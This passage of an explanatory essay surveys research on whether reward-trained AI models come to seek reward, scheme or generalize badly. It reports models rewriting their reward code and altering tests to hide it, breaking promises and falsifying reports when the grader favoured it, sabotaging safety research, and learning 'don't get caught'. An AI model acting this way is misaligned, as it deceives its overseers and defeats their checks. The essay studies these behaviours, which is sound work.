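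Several other motives do, and they would be hard to tell apart during training. One way to separate them is what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. Developers truthfully offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful, and the AI knows they will try to remove this tendency before deploying it.

| Motive | What the AI wants | What it does in an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High reward now | Takes the reward |
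| Influence-seeking | To go on shaping what the AI does once deployed | Behaves well, to avoid removal |
| Scheming | Something that deployment would help it get, such as power or paperclips | Usually behaves well, for the same reason |
| A mixture of narrow motives | For example, to pass tests and to please the reward model | Depends on the mixture |

Other considerations favour one motive over another. The reasoning that a schemer needs takes time, which favours simpler motives. Far more long-term goals would lead to scheming than there are kinds of reward-seeking, which favours scheming. Pretraining also matters, because many models finish training without discovering some of the reward hacks that would have raised their scores, so they stay closer to how they behaved before. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore didn't expect training to produce whichever motive scores highest.

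Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), which Mallen also wrote, explains why training might favor a reward-seeker over a schemer. A schemer needs extra machinery that amounts to "earn reward only while it serves the long-term goal". If earning reward is always the best strategy in training, that machinery never makes a difference and may disappear.

But the same reasoning favours other motives that are close to reward. Mallen calls the whole family *fitness-seekers*. Some want the reward for the episode. Others want the return on each action, which is the quantity that basic policy gradient methods use to decide how strongly to reinforce the action taken at time t:

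$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.05 at the next step. An agent that wants the highest total reward for the episode will wait, but one that wants the highest discounted return on its current action will take the 1 now, because 0.9 × 1.05 is 0.945. When a single reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models, the two agents behave identically, so training can't distinguish them. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* adds the wider possibility that an AI might seek reward for every model that shares its weights.

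An influence-seeker satisfies the non-reward claim, since it will give up reward to keep its influence. But Redwood Research expects such an AI to be harder to notice than a reward-seeker and more likely to try to take over. Developers might create one by catching reward-seekers and training against whatever gave them away.

Mallen later wrote in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that the model leaves out the important question of how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. A reader of *Fitness-Seekers* doubted that wanting to do well on evaluations would save a network much learning, because it would still have to learn how to do well on each one.

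*Physics of RL* (March 2026) turns this doubt into a calculation. It is a mathematical model with simulations, and it doesn't involve training any language models. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that include reasoning about reward and those that go straight to the task. In a simplified form,

$$\text{average reward} = p\,s + (1-p)\,d$$

where p is the share of attempts that include reasoning about reward, s is how well those attempts score, and d is how well the direct attempts score. Training raises p when s is greater than d, at a rate roughly proportional to p(1 − p)(s − d). Meanwhile, each approach improves with practice.

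Suppose an agent reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, while in the rest it works on the task directly and succeeds 50% of the time. The direct approach gets 99% of the practice, so its success rate may well catch up before reasoning about reward can become common.

Training on many tasks could change this, because what a model learns on one task partly carries over to others. If a fraction c carries over between any two of N equally similar tasks, learning speeds up by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)c. This can give reasoning about reward a large advantage. With 100 tasks, for example, if half of what the model learns about pursuing reward carries over, it learns that about 50 times faster. If only 5% of its direct skills carry over, it learns those about 6 times faster.

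In the simulations, a tendency to reason about reward could take over even if it was rare at the start, as long as the training was diverse enough. The rarer it was, the more tasks this took. This gives some support to Turner's remark about mazes and sonnets. But the result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as direct skills do. *Physics of RL* calls some of its other assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task directly never helps an attempt that reasons about reward. It suggests testing the theory on language models with known skills.

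Another toy model, Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, emphasizes where training starts. Strategies that a model happens to try early get more practice and can crowd out the others, so two models trained on the same reward could learn different things.

### Reward tampering and Turner's reassessment

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested for the most blatant kind of reward-seeking. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, the early ones by flattering users about their politics and later ones by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had not had in training. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered tests to avoid detection. A model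 that had not been trained on the gameable tasks never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

When Turner reassessed his essay in December 2025, he put the figure at 8 in about 33,000. By either count the model tampered in far less than 1% of trials, and he thought his essay had predicted this. But the comparison with the untrained model shows that practice in gaming made tampering more likely. As Turner acknowledged, the experiment tested only tampering, and an AI could choose actions for the sake of reward without touching the code that calculates it.

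By 2025, specification gaming was common in leading models, and people kept asking Turner whether this proved him wrong. He said it didn't, because his essay was about AIs that want the reward signal for its own sake.

He was also sceptical of models' written reasoning. If a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may value reward, or need it for some other goal. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what it has read about AIs.

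Investigators of real incidents face the same difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that July seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. An agent might want to understand a scorer because it values a high score, because it wants to know what the task requires, or because a good score would help it achieve something else.

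Turner did withdraw one argument. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to begin early in training to become an AI's main goal, and that an AI wouldn't know about reward that early. The argument fits a robot whose network starts blank, and people, who come to love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner said he hadn't understood this in 2022, when he mostly had robots in mind.

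He gave two more reasons why he had come to think reward optimization more likely. Language models may have learned from their training data that smart AIs always want reward, and may act accordingly once they consider themselves smart AIs. Developers could also probably make a model prioritize reward by telling or training it to.

Even so, he predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer by itself. To prove him wrong, a system trained this way would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time and also try to influence the reward signal, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. To refute his second prediction, about where such behaviour would come from, someone would also have to show that it didn't depend on stories about misbehaving AIs, for instance by reproducing it in a model that had never read about AI.

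### Setting the grader against the developer

The most direct test so far came seven months later from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave alike as long as the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed about the grader.

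The researchers couldn't just tell the models what the grader preferred. GPT-5.5, for example, recognized a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. So the researchers had a language model write thousands of false documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. One set implied that OpenAI's grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. Another set implied the reverse. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same coding tasks, and counted how often each wrote comprehensions. The documents described only the preferences of the grader and the leadership, so they gave the models no examples of reward-seeking AIs to imitate.

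The documents had to give the grader and leadership conflicting preferences. In earlier attempts, the documents gave only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that others shared it, so a model that wrote comprehensions might have been trying to please its users.

The researchers measured the difference between the two copies like this:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

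R₁ is how often the model writes comprehensions when it believes the grader wants them and the leadership doesn't, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the reverse. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. The logarithms matter when a rate is near 0% or 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while a rise from 50% to 59% multiplies them by about 1.4.

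To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. It did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. They thought the training had worked poorly on this version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

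They then tested four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, with the leadership and with fictional EU regulations, using three features of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whichever party they set against it, although the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less, which counts against the explanation that later snapshots simply took in the documents better.

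The choice of quotation marks or loop type is harmless, so they also tested whether the model would break a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its work. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. In the other, they said the reverse.

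| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The rates themselves are harder to interpret, because documents about honesty may make any model more honest. The early snapshot broke its promise less often after reading either set. But both sets discussed honesty, so this effect is unlikely to explain the difference between the columns. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

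Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. On short Python problems, believing that the grader preferred comprehensions to loops made the original gpt-oss-120b use comprehensions more often, by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for the version trained to reward hack. For Kimi K2.5, another openly available model, the increases were 2 and 15 points. Training a model to reward hack therefore seems to make it care more about what the grader wants.

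The results don't yet meet Turner's conditions. In the coding-style tests, the model could complete the task either way, so it never had to give up the task for reward. When the late snapshot believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the work undone, but an honest model would have done the same. One transcript, which the researchers picked by hand, does show the choice Turner described. A user asked for an odd number, the accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the user's request. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late snapshots aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, well short of 70%. Writing what the grader likes is also different from tampering with the reward signal.

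That last requirement makes Turner's 2025 prediction harder to refute than his 2022 definition would suggest. A model that gave even numbers whatever users asked for, because even numbers scored well, would be a reward optimizer by the 2022 definition. But it would refute the 2025 prediction only if it also tried to influence the reward itself.

The measure also can't show why a model follows the grader, because a schemer that does so to protect some other goal still counts as a reward-seeker. Evidence from models' internals doesn't settle this either. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, one of its recent models, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model was evidently using this representation, but its goal could have been reward or something else.

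Even with these uncertainties, the o3 results weaken the default form of the non-reward claim. Turner asked in 2022 for a specific explanation of why training would strengthen thoughts of getting reward. A plausible one now is that a model has already learned about graders, and training on many tasks reinforces working out what the grader will reward because this helps with most of them. In the one large training run that researchers have examined this way, models followed the grader more as training continued. Anyone who claims to have always known that trained agents don't seek reward has to explain why these models increasingly behaved as if they did. The snapshots had no safety training, however, so the results don't establish how the released o3 behaves.

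## Whether rewarded training makes values unpredictable or partly benign

An agent that doesn't want reward may still want something else, and people who accept the non-reward claim disagree about what. Turner's essay on reward was part of a series on this question. In *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers could learn a great deal about training AIs from how people acquire their values. Their theory is the main source of the benign-shaping claim.

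### Shard theory

A *shard* is an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person whose reward system responds to a friend's smile. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After this happens many times, the person has a friendship shard, which affects their choices when friends are around or could be.

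On this account, the trash robot would acquire several shards. One might activate when the robot sees a wrapper, and another when it holds something near the can. Because the trainers press the button when the robot bins trash, training mostly strengthens processing related to trash and cans. So the robot should end up caring at least partly about what the trainers intended, though it could also have a shard for red things.

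The theory also challenges the part of the proxy claim that holds a trained agent's goals to be unpredictable. *Shard Theory: An Overview* describes a research programme that aims to explain the systematic relationship between an agent's schedule of reinforcement and the values it learns. If researchers found that relationship, they could predict a trained agent's goals, but in 2022 nobody could work out from a record of rewards what values a large network would learn.

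The friendship example also makes the human evidence look more reassuring than it is, because the same kind of learning gives some people a gambling habit. Turner and Pope can reply that trainers choose what to reward in more detail than anyone designs a person's childhood.

Turner applied the theory to a simple goal by proposing a way to train an AI to value diamonds. One critic answered that this would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, trainers would have to reward it for many other things, and the critic expected those rewards to build goals that have little to do with diamonds. The critic accepted that rewarding an AI for reaching diamonds would make it care about them to some extent, but argued that this goal would have to compete with the others.

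### Pope's account of ice cream

In 2023 Yudkowsky used his evolution analogy again on a podcast. Humans evolved to want strawberries, honey and freshly killed gazelle, he said, and then ice cream came along and suited their taste buds better than anything their ancestors had eaten. Pope, who put the chance of AI doom at about 5%, published a long reply. He thought the story looked different once one described how an individual comes to like ice cream:

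1. Evolution left humans with brain circuits that produce reward when they eat sugar, fat and salt.
2. A person today eats ice cream, and those circuits fire.
3. The brain's learning process makes the person more inclined to eat ice cream again.

In this version, reward is a signal inside the brain, not success at passing on genes. The person did something, got reward for it and now does it more, as expected of a reinforcement learner. Pope's lesson for AI was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He didn't claim this was easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions will reward.

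When a critic asked whether Pope's proposal was simply to use the true reward function, Pope answered that he wasn't proposing anything. A bad behaviour can arise because training directly taught it, or for other reasons, such as the AI learning a spurious correlation or hiding its intentions. Ice cream is an example of direct teaching. The scenarios that most worry researchers are not, because the AI in them behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards. Pope was right that ice cream illustrates these scenarios poorly, but that doesn't make them less likely. The trainers of the robot that seeks red containers still have no bad action to withhold reward from.

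Someone else in the discussion made the better objection that an intelligent agent will eventually leave its curated training data and have new experiences. If it is still learning then, its developers will have chosen the mechanism that gives out rewards, but not each reward. Similarly, the human reward system evolved before ice cream existed. Another reader replied that developers needn't let a system learn in the world. They could record whatever surprised it, build those events into a simulator and retrain it in batches. Pope's advice is therefore more practical for an AI that stops learning before release than for one that never stops.

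Whether someone could have predicted that humans would like ice cream depends on what they knew. Someone who understood the brain's reward circuits and saw an ice cream shop open could have predicted queues, but not someone who knew only that evolution favours descendants. In a version of Yudkowsky's argument, an outside observer guesses that humans would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes. After someone tried the recipe, readers discussed what it would mean if people preferred it to ice cream. One pointed out that people might be eating ice cream only because bear fat is impractical. If so, they would switch once they could eat whatever they liked, and the observer's simple guess would come true. According to Yudkowsky's argument, such guesses should fail exactly when an agent gains new options.

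### Is training an AI like evolution?

Pope's more general objection was that the analogy compares the wrong things. He described three levels that every learning system has:

| Level | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights (parameters) |
| Applies it to the current situation | Neural activity | Activations |

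Evolution acts on the top row. It can change which foods produce reward, but it can't write a liking for gazelle into the connections between a person's neurons. Reinforcement learning on a neural network acts on the middle row, where the values are.

A little notation makes the consequence clearer. Write *L*(*g*, *e*) for the person who results when genome *g* learns in environment *e*. The ice cream story compares

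$$L(g, e_{\text{ancient}}) \quad \text{with} \quad L(g, e_{\text{modern}})$$

These are two people who learned from different experiences, so nobody should be surprised that one likes gazelle and the other likes ice cream. When developers worry about releasing an AI, they have one trained policy, π_θ, and want to compare its behaviour on familiar inputs with its behaviour on new ones:

$$\pi_\theta(x_{\text{training}}) \quad \text{with} \quad \pi_\theta(x_{\text{new}})$$

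Pope expected behavior to differ more between two systems with different training than within one system whose inputs change. If so, the analogy makes trained AIs look less stable than they are.

He also thought evolution could not have made people want to spread their genes, because ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness for a reward circuit to attach a desire to. He compared this to landing a plane at a particular airport by adjusting only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. An AI, by contrast, will probably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

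Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applied similar reasoning to the fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow whatever kept it safe. Animals perform billions of learning steps in a lifetime and lose nearly everything they learned when they die, while the genome changes only slightly. Humans advanced so suddenly because they began to pass on what they had learned. Pope wrote that to reproduce this, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective didn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. A later reader thought that models reasoning at enormous length about hard problems were approaching those conditions.

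One critic said that Pope's standard would rule out most historical comparisons, since any two events differ once their mechanisms are known in enough detail. Another defended a modified analogy, in which a language model's long training shapes how it interprets a particular conversation, much as a genome shapes a brain that goes on to live a particular life. This analogy fits better if the model can learn a lot within a conversation.

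Pope's objections seriously weaken evolution as evidence about how far an AI's goals will stray. They do not affect the 2007 argument about the sweet tooth, which needs only one example. Pope also wrote that optimizing a network for an objective "almost never" gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that trained agents do not aim to maximize reward, but they disagree about what the agents aim for instead.

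### "AI is easy to control"

Later in 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, published the essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, found that estimate much too low in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

Belrose and Pope stressed that developers can inspect and change every parameter of a network, which nobody can do to a child or an employee. In their view, gradient descent, the procedure that computes how to adjust each parameter, would tend to dismantle the circuits behind a secret plot and reuse them for something that improves performance. Byrnes objected that a person can keep a desire secret for years without acting on it, and the brain won't necessarily overwrite it. Belrose found this unconvincing and, speaking for herself, said the argument should hold wherever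 developers align an AI by optimizing its internals directly, not just for systems like language models.

The policy gradient formula supports each of them in part. If a circuit makes the robot perform worse in training, the update tends to weaken it. If the circuit has no effect on what the robot does in training, changing it slightly doesn't change the return, so the update doesn't tend to remove it. Training may still recycle the circuit because a network has limited room, as Belrose and Pope expected, but how much room a large network has to spare is an empirical question.

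Pope had also argued that trained minds will vary much less than Yudkowsky thinks. Yudkowsky pictures a vast space of possible minds with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope answered that real high-dimensional data almost always cluster in a small part of the space. As evidence, he cited an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters that researchers could train by adjusting only 40 numbers. He expected AIs to resemble people fairly closely, partly because they learn from human text.

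This is evidence that similar training gives similar results, which counts against the idea that an AI's goals are random. It doesn't show that the results are good, since a thousand trash robots trained in the same yard could all learn the same wrong goal, such as seeking red containers.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* rejects the benign-shaping claim for a different reason. It predicts that an AI will easily work out what people want, but that the things it cares about will match those wishes only at first, while its situation and abilities are narrow. On this view, people eat ice cream and use birth control because of what they care about, not because they misjudge which behaviour spreads their genes.

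That only partly answers Pope's point about concepts. An AI can understand human values without sharing them, but if it has a concept of them early, training can at least attach a motive to that concept, which evolution couldn't do with genetic fitness.

### How much a near miss matters

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would be fatal even if training gave it values close to the intended ones, because it would push the world to whatever extreme those values favour. This argument allows for training that makes values partly benign, unlike their claim that training will probably miss the intended values by a wide margin.

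For a simplified example, imagine an AI that divides a town's land between gardens, with share *x*, and houses, with share *y*. The residents want both, and their satisfaction is

$$V = 2\sqrt{xy}, \qquad x + y = 1$$

V is 1 when the land is split equally and 0 when either use disappears. The AI has learned to value 0.51*x* + 0.49*y*, which looks like a small mistake. If the land starts equally split and the AI can reassign only 5% of it, it makes the town 55% gardens and V falls to 0.995. If it controls all the land, it turns the whole town into gardens and V falls to 0.

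A mistake of a different form does much less damage. An AI that values 0.51√*x* + 0.49√*y* also cares slightly too much about gardens, but the more it has of either good, the less it values any extra. With complete control, it would choose about 52% gardens, and V would be 0.999. So the danger from a near miss depends on the kind of mistake as well as its size. The example can't show which kind training tends to produce.

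Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to start a job at Anthropic, addressed this argument in a long essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He accepted that optimizing very hard for long-term values that aren't exactly right would create a roughly worthless world, at least if those values give no real weight to anything that is exactly right. He also thought that today's methods would probably produce somewhat alien motives. But he argued that developers need AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, not an AI with long-term values anyone would trust to run the universe.

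This changes how much error people can tolerate. Carlsmith imagined one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to equally honest behaviour in training. If each uses its concept to rule out dishonest actions, the second is safe as long as the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compared this to an image classifier, which doesn't see cats as people do and can be fooled by a carefully altered picture, but can still reliably recognize cats in ordinary pictures it has never seen before. Asking it to design the most catlike image possible would test its concept much more harshly.

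Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book that an AI with a great many preferences will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy, which will give it a reason to take over. Carlsmith replied that an AI with such a reason might still decide against it, because it has a stronger aversion to the methods it would have to use or because it fears failure. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works best for an AI so powerful that it could take over with almost no effort or risk, while Carlsmith was mainly discussing less powerful AIs that could help with safety research.

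Carlsmith describes problems with his own proposal. An AI that wants to make money and refuses to lie may find a harmful plan that involves no lies. A large enough prize will outweigh an aversion to lying that is too weak, but an aversion that is too strong may make the AI too cautious to be useful. Alien motives also make it harder to predict how an AI will apply its rules in new situations. Relying on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power seemed "extremely dangerous" to Carlsmith, though he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

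Carlsmith therefore accepts a modest version of the benign-shaping claim. He thinks simple training methods have produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new situations. He complains that worried researchers count an AI's strange outbursts as evidence while ignoring how rare they are. He thinks that if future AIs follow instructions about as reliably as current chatbots, people could get a great deal of safety research out of them. He doesn't infer that the same methods would be safe for a superintelligence.

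### Byrnes on where good behaviour comes from

The good behaviour of current models supports the view that rewarded training makes values partly benign only if reward produced that behaviour. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, agrees that these models are mostly nice but attributes this mostly to pretraining. A model that learns to predict human text also learns to produce it, so when people in the text are kind, the model tends to be kind. Later training favours some of these learned patterns over others.

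He illustrated this with a made-up example. A network with random parameters has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a certain difficult proof. After pretraining the chance is 0.1%, after training on human or AI feedback it is 1%, and after training on tasks with checkable answers it is 30%. One can measure each stage's contribution in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability:

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.01}{0.001} \approx 3.3, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.3}{0.01} \approx 4.9$$

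Pretraining supplies about 95% of the total. Byrnes invented the probabilities, so the calculation only illustrates his claim that imitation contributes nearly everything.

The AIs Byrnes fears would learn differently. Like human brains, they would model the world and plan to get what they value, and their values would come from reward. Such an AI would learn facts from watching people, but it wouldn't pick up their motives. If it saw someone queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it wouldn't want to queue unless it already wanted ice cream. Most humans are also motivated to fit in and to care about others, and Byrnes thinks this makes them overlook how unusual such motives would be in a machine.

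He expects a capable learner rewarded for good behaviour to learn "don't get caught" rather than "don't do bad things". The trainers can penalize only what they notice, so their rewards fit both rules equally well.

Today's models could move in this direction too. Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else. If these start at 20%, 1% and 79%, training on human feedback leaves about 95% lasting niceness and 5% that would turn, because it removes most of the last group but can't distinguish between the first two. Training for success on hard tasks then favours whatever works, and Byrnes expects it to increase the treacherous share. Højmark and colleagues' 2026 tests of OpenAI's o3 give this some support, since the snapshots they tested sided with the grader more as capabilities training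 continued. Siding with the grader isn't betrayal, though, and their test couldn't detect a plan to wait for an opportunity.

Byrnes therefore denies the benign-shaping claim in its usual form, both as an explanation of current models and as a forecast. But he does think reward can produce good values. He believes the human genome creates compassion through a reward function that would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code to write, and he is trying to work out that code. He also rejects part of Yudkowsky's analogy, because evolution had to produce drives that then shaped people's desires, whereas AI programmers will be able to write the drives themselves, which removes one of the two steps at which things can go wrong.

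Despite his pessimism, Byrnes agrees with shard theory's Turner and Pope that human kindness comes from reward during a person's lifetime. They disagree about how special the reward has to be. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows a reward function that would make a brain-like AI kind, and that scoring its outward behaviour won't achieve this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that techniques such as human feedback could carry over to brain-like AI, and that developers would probably reach it gradually, perhaps with language models as components.

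### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments on existing systems can test how precisely rewarded training determines an agent's goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

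Suppose the coin is away from the end in a share *q* of the training levels, and an agent that just runs to the end misses it there with probability *m*. If the coin is worth 1, an agent that always goes for the coin earns more per level by

$$\Delta = q\,m$$

If *q* is 0, there is no difference for training to act on. If *q* is 2% and *m* is 50%, the difference is only 0.01, but it recurs across an enormous number of attempts. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in only 2% of training levels made the failure much less common.

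The general outcome was predictable. Anyone who noticed that the coin never moved could have guessed that the agents might learn to go right, and the researchers designed the test with such a failure in mind. The details were harder to predict. In a related maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They generally chose the gem, so they had learned the colour rather than the shape, though the reward did not determine which they would learn.

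In 2023, Turner and several colleagues reported on a maze-solving network from this line of research, which had learned to find cheese near the top right corner. It pursued several goals depending on the context, sometimes heading for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. They also found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly steer the agent by changing them. These results fit what shard theory would predict, and they mean that researchers may still be able to find a goal by looking inside a trained network, even if nobody predicted that goal from the rewards.

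All these networks were trained from scratch on only their own game, so they can't show whether an AI that already understands why people collect coins would make the same mistake. Pretraining might help such an AI guess the intended goal, or a more capable one might recognize that goal and pursue something else.

### Rewarding the right answers for the wrong reasons

Pope's advice not to reward bad actions suggests an experiment in which trainers reward only good ones. Ariana Azarbal, Alex Turner and colleagues did something close to this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025). They gave a language model programming problems that it could solve honestly or by writing code to satisfy a faulty test, and added an instruction that encouraged it to cheat. They then discarded every dishonest answer and trained the model only on the honest ones, with the instruction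 removed from the training examples. After this training, the model cheated more often than before.

Their explanation was that the instruction made the model's written reasoning focus more on the tests and how to pass them, even in some cases where it still solved the problem properly. Training on those examples taught the model to reason this way without the instruction. This fits the policy gradient formula, under which training reinforces the reasoning along with the answer.

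Turner's 2022 account gave a reason to expect this tendency, since it emphasized what an agent was thinking about when reward arrived. The researchers still called the effect surprising. Someone who looked only at which answers the trainers approved would have predicted less cheating, and nobody could have worked out from those labels how much more the model would cheat.

The result weakens any version of benign shaping based only on outcomes. It is less of a problem for shard theory, which is about the thoughts that reward strengthens. The researchers deliberately created the mismatch by adding an instruction and then deleting it, and they trained on selected answers instead of running full reinforcement learning. So the experiment shows that perfect labels can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary training. It also can't show whether a more capable model would do honest work while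 reasoning about cheating in a form that no one can read.

### The same cheating with a different meaning

Researchers have also studied what happens when trainers do reward bad actions. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model further documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit with a success code before the tests could run.

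The model learned to cheat, as expected. Around the time cheating became common, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help with code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted more independently.

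The researchers then changed the instructions in some training runs to say that cheating was acceptable, for example because it would help the developers understand their training environments. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases and still got rewarded for it, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic calls this technique *inoculation prompting* and said it had begun using it in its own training.

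A plausible explanation is that, in the human writing used for pretraining, people who cheat when they shouldn't are often dishonest in other ways. Reinforcing forbidden cheating may therefore also reinforce a model's general picture of itself as untrustworthy. Permitted cheating, like bluffing in poker, doesn't have this association with dishonesty.

Someone who knew only the rewards could not have predicted the difference, because both versions of the training rewarded the same cheats. By November 2025, people who knew the recent literature could have foreseen the tendency. In February, Jan Betley and colleagues had reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it hostile on unrelated subjects. This hostility, which surprised them, disappeared if the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Neither experiment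 would have let anyone foresee particular behaviours, such as sabotage of this research project, or how often they would occur.

These results count against a strong benign-shaping claim, because the model learned more from flawed rewards than how to exploit the flaw. They also count against the strong proxy claim, because changing the wording altered the model's broader behaviour in a direction the researchers intended. What a language model learns from reward seems to depend heavily on what the rewarded action already means to it.

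The extent of this control is uncertain. Researchers had supplied the model with the cheats, and its bad intentions were often easy to find in its reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that more capable models might cheat in ways that are harder to detect and hide their misbehaviour better. Inoculation also relies on associations from human text, so if Byrnes is right that future systems will get their values almost entirely from reward, developers may have no such associations to use.

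## How the confusion works in three disputes over what was already known

Yudkowsky and Turner agree that a system trained by reward need not end up wanting reward, and the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization" makes the same point. Yudkowsky, Turner and others have still argued for years about who understood this before July 2022. In three of these arguments, the evidence was real but often supported a different claim from the one in dispute.

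### Did "AGI Ruin" predict that AIs would seek reward?

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. In December 2025, Turner cited it as an example of how prominent thinkers had confidently predicted doom from reward optimization, which they seemed to assume would follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. As far as he could remember, the list was the most upvoted post in the history of the forum LessWrong, and nobody else had challenged its argument about reward optimization.

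Item 16 of the list is almost the opposite of what Turner described. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans don't explicitly pursue genetic fitness, and wrote that training on even a very exact and simple loss function "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction". This is the non-reward claim applied to machine learning. He thought this alone would defeat any safety plan that relied on an AI adopting its training objective.

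Item 18 is about reward signals that people generate. An AI can earn a high reward by doing what people want, or by deceiving them or replacing them with something that sends the signal. So "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal", Yudkowsky wrote, an AI that optimized strongly for the signal would kill everyone. Two items earlier, he had said he didn't expect that condition to hold. In item 20, he likewise wrote that an AI would kill its human operators if it perfectly learned and maximized the rewards they hand out.

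Taken together, these items are an argument by cases. Let *r* be the probability that training produces an AI that wants reward, *d*ᵣ the probability that such an AI kills everyone, and *d*ₒ the same probability for an AI that wants something else. The total risk is

$$P(\text{doom}) = r\,d_r + (1-r)\,d_o$$

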